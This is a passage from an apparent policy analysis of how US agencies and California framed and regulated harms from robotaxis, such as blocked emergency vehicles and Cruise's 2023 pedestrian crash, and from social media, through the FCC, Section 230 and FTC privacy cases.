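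Under the order, a crash is a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must also report an impact that didn't involve its car directly if the car allegedly contributed, for example by braking suddenly. It doesn't have to report incidents in which there was no impact.

One night in April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire tried to pass a double-parked garbage truck by using the oncoming lane, but a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had stopped there. The engine got through only after the garbage truck's driver ran back and moved the truck. City officials later told state regulators that the incident had slowed the response to a fire that caused property damage and injuries. Because there was no collision, the order did not require Cruise to report the incident.

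NHTSA could still learn of such events in other ways. In December 2022 it opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised. It said the stopped cars could endanger stranded passengers and be unexpected obstacles to other road users. The investigation ended in August 2024 after a recall over unexpected braking. Existing law therefore let NHTSA investigate cars that had stopped without hitting anything. But the agency had no regular count of stoppages, so it had to rely on the same kinds of haphazard sources it had used for crashes before the order.

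The order produces useful evidence about what it covers. Between June and December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. NHTSA says its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls from June 2025 to July 2026. The agency narrowed the order in 2025, dropping some types of crash that had seldom led to further action. It is now preparing a rule to make the reporting requirements permanent. Its description of that plan refers only to the existing requirements and does not propose adding reports of blocked roads or emergency vehicles.

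This resembles the loop that Gusfield described between a framing and its evidence. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, reported 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over roughly 7 million miles. Such comparisons may well be right, and they matter a great deal, but nobody can make a similar national comparison for delayed ambulances. Filling other gaps in the evidence also depends on what companies volunteer. Markey (2026), the senator who had proposed privacy rules for drones, asked seven companies how often their cars needed guidance from remote staff. They refused to say, and in March 2026 he asked NHTSA to investigate.

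### San Francisco in 2022 and 2023

San Francisco had much better evidence than EPIC had when EPIC petitioned the FAA about drones, but little power to act on it. California had put its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in charge of permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and its Public Utilities Commission in charge of permits to carry passengers. The city could only petition those two agencies. In June 2022 the commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in part of the city at night.

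City agencies counted 92 incidents of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly in traffic between late May and the end of December 2022, 88% of them on streets with public transport. The companies did not have to report these stoppages, so officials relied on emergency calls, transit workers and social media. In January 2023 firefighters broke the window of a Cruise car to stop the car from running over their hoses. By August the fire department had recorded 55 cases of interference that year, and the city's transport agency had logged nearly 600 incidents of various kinds since 2022.

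These counts have obvious weaknesses. Human drivers block fire engines too, and the city had no comparable figure for them. It also could not say how many miles the automated cars had driven, or how many emergency scenes they had encountered, per incident. The companies disputed its interpretation. But the city had documented a specific harm and brought it to the regulators who controlled the permits.

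On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers but thought the technology could make roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma voted no because she wanted more information about interference with first responders first. The city had spent months asking the commission to collect the missing data.

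A week later a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed. Dozens of earlier reports about blocked fire crews had not led to any comparable restriction.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it found that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about them. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it video that stopped before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The utilities commission suspended Cruise's passenger permit the same day and later approved a $112,500 settlement for misleading the commission.

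NHTSA opened a defect investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what their software did after a collision. The Standing General Order also gave NHTSA grounds to penalize Cruise, whose early reports had left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

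The framing of harm explains only part of the difference between these responses and the August vote. The October crash seriously injured a woman, and Cruise's concealment would have provoked any regulator. Still, NHTSA could punish Cruise for concealing the dragging only because the order required companies to report crashes. It did not require them to report that a car had blocked an ambulance.

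### The letter of July 2026

Driverless fleets, mostly Waymo's, grew quickly after 2023, and so did reports of the cars interfering with emergency responders. A bystander's video showed a Waymo car blocking an ambulance after a gunman killed three people at a bar in Austin, Texas, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. In May 2026, another Waymo car partly blocked fire engines heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas, local media reported.

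On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over the previous several months (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called a car that cannot deal safely with first responders "a danger to the general public". He described the problem as a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases". He said the agency would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns.

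The letter shows that a first regulator can widen its attention without a new statute. But it came more than four years after the fire engine was blocked in San Francisco, and it imposed no specific duties. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's summary of that summer's policy changes, notes that the letter named no company and set no performance standard.

NHTSA mostly restated the harm as a safety defect. "Functional insufficiency" is an engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design cannot handle the situation. The term places the fault in the vehicle's performance, which the 1966 Act allows NHTSA to regulate. A car that drives into a fire scene fits the Act easily because it may hit a firefighter. A car that blocks an ambulance is a harder case because the injury may come entirely from the delay. Morrison's warning that "every second matters"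 suggests that he counted delay as a danger in itself. If NHTSA ordered a recall for delay alone, a manufacturer could argue that the Act concerns accidents.

NHTSA would not need to wait for a crash to act on dangerous driving. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said its fix was in place. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Passing a school bus is dangerous because a child may step out, so the case still rests on the risk of a crash and does not settle whether NHTSA may treat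 delay alone as a defect.

The agency's rulemaking also focuses on driving. In March 2026 it announced that it would develop performance requirements for automated driving. Morrison told Bloomberg that NHTSA wanted to identify "behavioral competencies" with tests to measure them, and hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends (reprinted in Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Responding to an emergency scene could well be one of these competencies. But the standard would have to be objective, so NHTSA could more easily require a car to recognise flashing lights than to avoid delaying rescuers in general. A United Nations regulation on automated driving, which the United States voted for in June 2026, takes a similar approach. The headings NHTSA lists from the draft cover the driving task, the user's interaction with the system,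 and the manufacturer's testing and safety management, but not congestion or passengers' data.

There is little public evidence of what the July meetings achieved. NHTSA did not mention them in its 31 July notice reviewing its recent work on automated vehicles, and it mentioned emergency responders only as a topic of a workshop held the previous November. A more visible step was the agency's plan, announced on 30 July, to revise its 2017 guidance to cover interactions with emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The guidance would not be binding, but Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that it could indicate which risks the agency considers unreasonable and so where it might enforce the law.

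NHTSA could also attach conditions to exemptions from its standards. It may grant an exemption, on terms it considers appropriate, if it finds that doing so serves the public interest and fits the Act. In July 2026 it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 of its robotaxis, which have no manual controls, each year for two years. Conditions on such exemptions could require companies to report every time their cars block an emergency vehicle, much as the FAA used conditions to address privacy at its test sites. These conditions would not apply to companies whose cars meet the ordinary standards, because those companies need no exemption.

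### What Texas and California did

The states acted before NHTSA wrote its letter. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring companies that operate driverless vehicles commercially to obtain state authorisation. They must also file a plan with the Department of Public Safety telling emergency workers how to deal with the vehicles. Enforcement began on 28 May 2026, and Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced an online process for public complaints about safety. Texans now have a place to send evidence, which the FAA never gave people living under drone flights. Texas cities gained less, because a 2017 state law bars them from regulating automated vehicles.

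California went further. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must report immobilised vehicles as well as collisions, so California now collects some of the evidence that San Francisco had to assemble from emergency calls and social media.

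These rules still did not require companies to send anyone to the scene. Writing for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that this could leave local emergency crews to deal with the stranded car. California enacted SB 1246 in September 2026 to address this. From July 2028, companies must immediately dispatch a local technician when they learn of a crash or other incident, or when emergency officials ask for one. They must also give the DMV quarterly data on obstructions and response times, and the DMV must publish summaries.

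SB 1246 also lets city attorneys and county counsel sue companies that violate certain provisions, and the local government that brings the case receives any penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports fines of up to $10,000 for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes. That threshold seems lenient, since a fire can spread through a building in much less time. Still, San Francisco, which could only petition state agencies in 2023, will be able to sue companies.

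This is fairly close to what Baumgartner and Jones would predict. The city failed to persuade one regulator, but its description of the problem succeeded in more receptive venues. The arrangement did not collapse, however. California's DMV, which had regulated driverless cars all along, extended its existing programme. It can also act quickly against dangers it already recognises. In November 2026 it banned Waymo from state freeways after cars drove through construction zones, citing an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

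The state rules have also influenced proposals in Congress. In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would require a hotline with a 30-second response time, and compliance within two minutes when officials close an area to driverless cars. Both figures match California's rules. The bill would also order NHTSA to set minimum standards for how automated cars support emergency responders, with civil penalties for violations. If it passed, it would largely remove doubt about whether delay falls within the agency's task. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* described separate bills on automated vehicles as unlikely to advance in the current session.

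Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In July 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state law, to avoid what he called a patchwork. A federal performance standard might have some of the same effect under the 1966 Act, if a court found that a state's rule covered the same aspect of performance. States could probably keep ordinary traffic laws, but a rule about how software reacts to a fire engine is harder to classify. As with Newton's drone ordinance, the federal agency can limit what others do about a harm without fully addressing it.

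### Fuel economy as a comparison within the same agency

Congress has repeatedly given NHTSA tasks unrelated to injury. The agency enforces laws against odometer fraud, and since 1975 it has regulated fuel economy. After the 1973 oil embargo made American dependence on imported fuel a national concern, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act required manufacturers to meet a standard for average fuel economy across the cars they sold. The Act set the standard at 18 miles per gallon for the 1978 model year, 19 for 1979, 20 for 1980 and 27.5 for 1985. It left the standards for 1981 to 1984 to the Transportation Department, which gave the job to NHTSA.

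NHTSA began regulating fuel consumption promptly, issuing the passenger car standards for all four years in 1977. As with the aircraft noise law of 1968, a safety agency began regulating a different harm soon after Congress told it to. This is good evidence that NHTSA's neglect of other harms comes partly from its mandate, and that engineers who study crashes can learn to regulate something else. Fuel consumption was also unusually easy to add, because the Environmental Protection Agency already tested cars for it, anyone could calculate what a gallon cost, and Congress had set a target. Congress has never set one for blocked ambulances or congestion.

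Congress can weaken a regulator's second mandate after granting it. For several years from the mid-1990s, it barred the Transportation Department from spending money to raise fuel economy standards, and the passenger car standard stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon from 1990 to 2010. In 2025 Congress reduced the civil penalty for missing the standards to zero, though NHTSA still has to set them.

NHTSA's original concern with crashes also shaped arguments about fuel economy. Manufacturers can save fuel by making cars lighter, but lighter cars may protect their occupants less well. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington sent a fuel economy decision back to NHTSA because the agency had not properly addressed the possibility that its standard would cause deaths. In 2020 the agency helped to weaken the standards in a rule with "safer" vehicles in its title, and it cited fewer crash deaths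 among the benefits. NHTSA had good reason to consider these deaths, and changes of administration explain much of the policy. But officials had to defend fuel economy standards in terms of crashes without having to defend brake standards in terms of fuel.

The 1975 Act also prohibits states from adopting their own fuel economy standards. Cities and states could similarly lose the powers they have now if NHTSA were given a mandate over robotaxi congestion or passengers' data, unless Congress preserved those powers.

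### Congestion, driver jobs and passenger data

NHTSA began paying attention to interference with emergency services partly because it resembles a safety problem. Other effects of automated cars have not drawn its attention, and each has ended up with a different institution.

Congestion has remained mostly a local matter. In 2019, San Francisco voters approved a tax on ride-hailing fares to pay for transport, and it covers rides in autonomous vehicles. The tax raises the price of a trip a little but does not limit how many cars drive around empty between passengers. California's new rules require companies to report how far their vehicles travel, which could help researchers measure their effect on congestion. NHTSA's crash reports would not show this effect, because cars can cause congestion without crashing.

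Drivers' jobs have had more political attention but little regulation. Congress ordered a study of how automation might affect truck and bus drivers, and the Transportation Department published it in January 2021. In California, unions backed bills to require a trained human in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The DMV opened the state's roads to such trucks in April 2026. SB 1246 will require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. This protects some jobs, although the legislature justified the bill on public safety grounds. The Eno Center for Transportation finds that neither party in Congress has a definite strategy on labour. Supporters of drivers' jobs have therefore done best when they could describe their demand as a safety measure.

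Passenger data came closer to having a federal rule. On 6 September 2017, less than a week before the Transportation Department dropped privacy from its guidance, the House passed a bill that would have required makers of automated cars to have a privacy plan, which the FTC would have enforced. The Senate never passed it. Under a 2015 federal law, the data in a car's crash recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee, but a robotaxi's owner is usually the robotaxi company. California's 2018 rules for driverless testing required companies to tell passengers what personal information they would collect and how they would use it.

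The FTC can also punish unfair or deceptive handling of data. In January 2025 it accused General Motors of collecting and selling drivers' location and driving records without properly informing them or getting their consent. That case concerned privately owned cars, but the FTC has the same power over robotaxi companies. Pedestrians have much weaker protection. Robotaxis film the streets continuously, and police have obtained the footage for criminal investigations. Like people under drones, the people filmed usually haven't agreed to the recording or to how it is used.

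## Social media: the communications regulator, the trade regulator and broken promises

The FTC, which pursued General Motors over drivers' data, has also been the main federal regulator of social media. The FCC already regulated telephone and broadcasting companies, but its statute gave it little authority over services like Facebook, and for most of those services' history it didn't want more. The FTC had a much broader statute and used it mainly to hold companies to their own privacy promises.

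### Why the FCC left social media alone

In 1980 the FCC decided to regulate basic transmission, such as telephone calls, but not "enhanced" services that used computers to store or process what people sent. Congress put a similar division into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act defines telecommunications as sending information the user chooses between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An information service lets people do things like store, retrieve or process information over a telecommunications network. Companies that sell telecommunications services to the public are common carriers, and the FCC can regulate their prices and practices. It has no comparable general power over information services.

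Facebook, which started in 2004, stores and ranks people's posts and chooses who sees them, so it is fairly clearly an information service. The FCC can sometimes regulate such a service to carry out a duty imposed by another part of its statute. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that general statements of congressional policy do not give the agency this power.

The FCC did not regulate websites even when it was expanding its authority. After it reclassified broadband providers as common carriers in 2015, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog asked it to make Google, Facebook and other sites honour users' requests not to be tracked. FCC staff dismissed the petition that November because the commission had said it did not intend to regulate such companies. As with EPIC's drone petition, the agency did not consider the evidence of harm. The FCC's 2016 privacy rules applied only to broadband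 providers and other carriers, and Congress repealed them the next year. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that broadband is an information service, which left the FCC with less authority over the networks that carry social media.

### Section 230 and the attempt to have the FCC interpret it

The 1996 Act also contained Section 230, which limits websites' liability for what their users post. A New York court had ruled in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress did not want to discourage moderation, so Section 230 bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. It separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Section 230 has exceptions, including one for federal criminal law.

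Section 230 does not mention the FCC, and for more than two decades courts interpreted it without the agency's help. That nearly changed in 2020, after President Trump issued an executive order on social media. Cooley's *NTIA Asks FCC to Broaden Internet Platforms’ Liability for Third-Party Content* (2020) explains that the order required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had convened the talks on drone privacy, to petition the FCC for rules interpreting the section. The proposed rules would have made platforms more liable for both users' posts and their own moderation.

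Supporters argued that Congress had placed Section 230 within the Communications Act, which the FCC has general authority to carry out through rules. Opponents replied that Congress had given the agency no role in lawsuits against websites. FCC chairman Ajit Pai promised in October 2020 to begin a rulemaking, but he abandoned the plan with 13 days left in office, according to Hollister, in *FCC chairman Ajit Pai gave up on his legally dicey attempt*.

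The FCC's legal position has since weakened. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Post-Loper Debate on Section 230 and the FCC* (2025) describes an exchange between two commentators who disagreed about the FCC's role but agreed that it could no longer issue binding interpretations of statutes. At most, it could offer an opinion that courts might find persuasive.

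Brendan Carr, who became chairman in January 2025, nonetheless wanted the FCC to "take another look at Section 230" (Reason, 2025). He was reportedly considering an advisory opinion, which another commissioner, Anna Gomez, called an attempt to increase government control of online speech (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC’s Gomez Slams Rumored Section 230 Advisory Opinion*, 2025). By September Carr described his approach as "trust but verify", because he approved of changes the companies were making. PolitiFact's *Trump hasn’t spoken about Section 230 in more than three years* found in February 2026 that the FCC was reluctant to get involved and that a bipartisan Senate bill to end Section 230 on 1 January 2027 had not advanced. The FCC therefore still has no rules on how social media companies treat posts or personal data.

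The FCC might not have addressed most of social media's harms even if Pai had finished his rulemaking. Officials wanted the agency involved largely because they thought platforms removed too many conservative posts. Crowell & Moring's *Is Section 230 Going to Change?* describes a Justice Department forum on "Big-Tech censorship" at which Carr promised to "smash the censorship cartel". An FCC concerned mainly with removed posts would have had little reason to study what Facebook did with its users' data.

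### The FTC's two tests

Section 230 left the FTC free to police companies' privacy promises, because those promises are the companies' own statements, not their users'. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices that dates from 1938 and covers most of the economy. Solow-Niederman calls the agency an "accidental privacy regulator" because it came to regulate privacy by applying its experience with false advertising to personal data.

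The FTC treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, to their detriment. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide.

The FTC can find a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC may also consider established public policy, but not as the primary basis for its decision.

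Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness. The advertising company Turn told people in its privacy policy that they could opt out of tracking by blocking cookies in their browsers. According to the FTC's 2017 complaint, Turn kept tracking people who did this, using an identifier that Verizon attached to their mobile traffic. The FTC needed only to compare the promise with the conduct. If Turn had promised nothing, the FTC would have had to show that the tracking itself injured people substantially, and that the injury outweighed the value of what the advertising paid for. Commissioners disagree about such questions, and they give a company more to contest in court.

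The deception test gives companies a reason to promise little. Two Republican commissioners raised a version of this problem in 2015, when they dissented from the FTC's 3-to-2 vote to settle with Nomi Technologies, which tracked shoppers' phones. Nomi had said people could opt out in stores, but they could do so only on its website. One dissenter, Joshua Wright, warned that such cases would deter companies from voluntarily offering choices and information. Congress built the same weakness into the FTC's role in drone privacy, which depends on the operator having a privacy policy to violate.

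### Facebook's orders

In December 2009 Facebook changed its privacy settings and made public some information that users had been able to hide, such as their lists of friends. EPIC and other groups complained to the FTC within days. Unlike the FAA, the FTC could treat a privacy complaint as part of its task. In November 2011 it announced a settlement of charges that Facebook had repeatedly broken its promises. According to the FTC, Facebook told users they could limit information to friends, but apps that those friends used could collect it too. The FTC also charged that Facebook had falsely claimed to comply with an international privacy programme. Most of the charges were for deception, but the FTC called one part of the 2009 change unfair because Facebook had applied it, without users' informed consent, to information it already held.

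The final order, issued in 2012, had a 20-year term. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before overriding their settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have outside assessors review it every two years. Facebook paid no penalty, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can seek penalties if the company then violates an order.

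In March 2018 journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. Only about 270,000 people had installed the quiz app, but it also collected information about their friends, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The FTC had described essentially the same problem with friends' apps in 2011, and the assessors' regular reviews had not stopped it.

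In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for violating the 2012 order. The money went to the Treasury, not to users. A new order required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board, a privacy review of each new product, and regular certifications of compliance from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. It placed few limits on what data the company could collect or how it could use the data for advertising. The commission approved the settlement 3 to 2. One dissenter, Rohit Chopra, argued that it left in place the financial incentives that had led to the violations. The majority replied that Congress should decide how much data companies may collect and monetise.

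The penalty shows that a regulator focused on broken promises can impose a very large sanction. But the trade regulator penalized Facebook for disobeying an order about its promises, so a competitor that collected just as much data but said little about it would not have faced such a penalty.

The FTC tried to go further in May 2023, when it alleged that Facebook had violated the new order and misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. It proposed to bar Meta (formerly Facebook) from profiting from the data of users under 18, which would have limited the business itself. Meta sued, and federal judges declined to halt the proceeding in November 2023 and March 2024. The commission had still not adopted the change when its leadership changed in January 2025. The FTC also sued Meta under its other main mandate, competition, seeking to separate Instagram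 and WhatsApp from the company. It lost at trial in November 2025 and appealed.

Users and the state of Texas won settlements over conduct that the FTC had handled partly as deception. Facebook agreed to pay $725 million to settle users' claims over Cambridge Analytica and similar data sharing. It also paid $650 million to settle a class action in Illinois and $1.4 billion to settle with Texas, both over facial recognition. Both states' laws restrict collecting biometric data without notice and consent, so the plaintiffs did not need to prove that Facebook had made a false statement. The FTC's 2019 complaint about facial recognition had centred on misleading descriptions of the setting that controlled it.

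### What the FTC's cases have in common

Facebook's case was unusually large, but its legal theory was fairly typical. Solow-Niederman examined 147 complaints, which were all those that the FTC filed between 5 March 2013 and 5 March 2023 and listed under "Privacy and Security" on its website, except one under seal. Of these, 86 (59%) relied on deception alone, and nearly three quarters alleged deception either alone or together with unfairness.

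Fifty of the 86 cases alleged only that a company had falsely claimed to take part in an international privacy programme. These programmes set conditions for moving personal data to the United States from places such as Europe. A false claim was a violation whether or not the company had misused anyone's data, so the FTC could establish one by checking the company's website against the list of participants. It often announced many cases together, including 13 on one day in August 2015.

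The FTC was cautious even when it alleged unfairness. Half of the 38 complaints that included an unfairness claim focused on data security, where the agency could point to accepted industry practice. It first did this in 2005, when it faulted the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club for failures such as not encrypting customers' information. Fifteen of the 38 relied on unfairness without deception, and ten of those involved intrusion into the home or information that people already considered sensitive, such as financial or children's data. In 2014, for example, the FTC sued two debt brokers that had exposed the personal details of tens of thousands of people while trying to sell their debts online.

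The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog found a similar pattern in an earlier count, published in 2014. Of 154 privacy complaints, 87 clearly relied on deception and 46 on unfairness. Deception's 56% share is close to Solow-Niederman's 59%, but the two counts used different criteria. Solow-Niederman's 86 excludes complaints that also alleged unfairness, while Solove and Hartzog counted those that "unambiguously relied" on a theory of deception. The two studies support the conclusion that deception dominated for a long time, but they cannot show whether its share rose or fell.

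Neither count can show how many harms the FTC ignored, because a list of complaints leaves out investigations that staff closed, cases they never proposed, and injuries nobody reported. Deception might also dominate the complaints because companies often lie. Solow-Niederman acknowledges that the pattern is consistent with an agency that wants to save resources and avoid controversy, but does not prove that those motives caused it. The totals also give a false claim on a small company's website the same weight as the case against Facebook.

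The sample is also limited as a guide to excluded harms because the FTC chose the category. A complaint about an app that kept teenagers awake at night without misusing their data might not count as "privacy and security". Finding out what the FTC passed over would require comparing its closed files and the complaints it received with independent evidence of injury.

### Advertising to children and the FTC's later caution

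The FTC was much bolder in the 1970s. In 1978 its staff proposed to ban all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that advertisers were trying to sell them something. They also proposed to ban advertisements to older children for the sugary foods that posed the greatest risk to their teeth. The dispute became known as KidVid. Food companies, broadcasters and advertisers fought the plan, and a *Washington Post* editorial accused the FTC of trying to become a "national nanny".

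Congress responded by letting the agency's funding lapse briefly in 1980 and passing a law that barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for a rule on children's advertising. The law also added steps to the FTC's rulemaking procedure. The agency dropped the proposal the next year. By then it had published a narrower account of unfairness, which Congress largely wrote into the FTC Act in 1994.

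Solow-Niederman reports that the memory of KidVid long shaped what the FTC was willing to do. Its staff had learned that pursuing a broad theory of harm could put their funding at risk, while a case about a false statement probably would not. This is a fairly clear example of path dependence, because the penalty for one broad case made later ones look riskier. It helps explain why the FTC's privacy work stayed narrower than its statute allowed.

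Some legal scholars dispute this account. Luke Herrine and Kurt Walters argue that officials' belief in free markets, rather than any legal restriction, kept the agency cautious. Their argument has some force, since Congress did not stop the FTC from bringing individual unfairness cases, and the agency could have brought more. A lack of money also mattered. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, testified that the agency was smaller than it had been in 1980, despite having about 80 more statutes to enforce. These causes probably reinforced one another, because an agency with few staff and hostile overseers has good reason to choose cases it can win.

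The FTC acted more quickly on children's privacy when Congress told it to. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 required websites to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, and the FTC issued a rule the next year. The FAA had responded about as quickly to its noise mandate, and NHTSA to its fuel economy mandate.

### The move towards "data abuses"

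The FTC's work on data broadened considerably in the 2020s, although its basic statute stayed the same. In the 2026 law review article *From Privacy to the Data Economy*, Angel traced the change through 112 FTC documents published between May 2018 and January 2025 and checked the findings in informal conversations with former employees. Angel finds that the change started with Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner who was urging reform in 2019 under a Republican chair. Many people credit Lina Khan, who became chair later, in June 2021.

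In a speech that September, Slaughter proposed to "tweak the framing" from privacy to "data abuses". Slaughter thought the word "privacy" focused attention on whether companies had permission to collect information. The new term would also cover what they did with it, such as directing manipulative content at people or making discriminatory decisions about them. Slaughter later added misinformation and the surveillance of workers to the list. The FTC would ask for better consent forms if the problem was a lack of consent, but it might need to prohibit some practices outright if the problem was the business model.

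In August 2022 the FTC issued a notice with 95 questions, asking for public comment on possible rules about "commercial surveillance" and data security. The injuries mentioned in the notice, which Angel groups into physical, economic, reputational, psychological and equality harms, included depression and eating disorders among young people. The FTC was considering limits on data practices that would apply even when users had consented.

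The notice was only a preliminary step, which Congress had added in 1980 in response to KidVid. To propose a rule, the FTC would also have had to show that the unfair or deceptive practices were widespread. It did not propose one in the two and a half years before the administration changed. The KidVid dispute therefore slowed the FTC by adding to its rulemaking procedure as well as by making its staff cautious.

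Individual cases moved faster. In August 2022 the FTC sued Kochava, a data broker, for selling location data that could reveal, for example, visits to medical clinics, places of worship and domestic violence shelters. The complaint alleged only unfairness. A year earlier, in a case against the advertising company OpenX, the FTC had dealt with location data by alleging false statements. Solow-Niederman attributes the change partly to a growing consensus that location data is sensitive, which journalists, state attorneys general and members of Congress had helped build over nearly a decade.

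Unlike most companies, Kochava fought the case. In May 2023 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not adequately shown a significant risk of concrete harm, but he let the agency amend it, and in February 2024 he allowed the amended complaint to proceed. The FTC also reached settlements with several other location data companies that year. It had mostly addressed this kind of injury through deception claims, but it showed that it could pursue the injury itself under the same statute once its leaders were willing to spend the money and risk losing. This is good evidence that a first framing isn't permanent, though the change came roughly 25 years after the FTC took up online privacy.

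### What survived the change of administration

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, became chairman in January 2025, and Khan left the agency. In March President Trump dismissed Slaughter and the other remaining Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya, so none of the main officials behind the new framing remained. An executive order had also required independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review. Angel concludes that the commercial surveillance rulemaking appears defunct and expects the FTC to drop the term as well.

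The FTC's work on location data was the part of its new approach that survived, and it was also the part closest to the older idea of consent. In December 2024, Ferguson partly supported two cases against data brokers. He agreed that selling people's precise location without adequate consent could be unfair, but rejected the claim that sorting people into sensitive categories was unfair in itself. In January 2026, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC finalised its order against General Motors over drivers' location and behaviour data.

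The FTC's concern for children also survived, but its explanation of the problem changed. Under Khan, the agency had planned a workshop called "The Attention Economy: Monopolizing Kids' Time Online", which would have linked harm to children with the market power of large platforms. The new leadership held it in June 2025 under the subtitle "How Big Tech Firms Exploit Children and Hurt Families". It covered addictive design, parental authority and age verification, but no longer antitrust. The FTC has since extended its concern for children to companion chatbots.

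The agency has also kept some of its interest in how platforms make money. On 24 September 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering whether to update its rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies to address platforms' role. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the agency used its notice to blame platforms that "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether or not the advertisers are legitimate. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency's complaint that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

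Khan might well have made that argument about incentives. But the FTC was now applying it to fraud, which has an obvious financial cost and has long been part of the agency's work, and not to the psychological and equality harms in the 2022 notice. The pattern resembles NHTSA's treatment of blocked emergency vehicles, a problem that gained attention once officials could describe it as a safety defect.

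The proposal has also brought Section 230 back into federal rulemaking. The FTC reads the section as protecting platforms that passively host other people's content, but not those that recommend or promote it. TechFreedom, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, points out in *FTC's Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* that the first Trump administration put the same theories to the FCC in 2020. The group argues that all but one of the federal appeals court decisions on the question go against the FTC. The exception is *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the court treated a platform's recommendations as its own speech. The FTC can still base a rule on its reading, but after *Loper Bright* the courts need not defer to that reading.

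Courts have meanwhile narrowed Section 230's protection without either agency acting first. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled, in litigation over young users' mental health, that the law gives companies a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230* that the law's main value lay in letting websites end weak cases before paying for a long defence.

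## Social media: how harm to young users reached courts and legislatures

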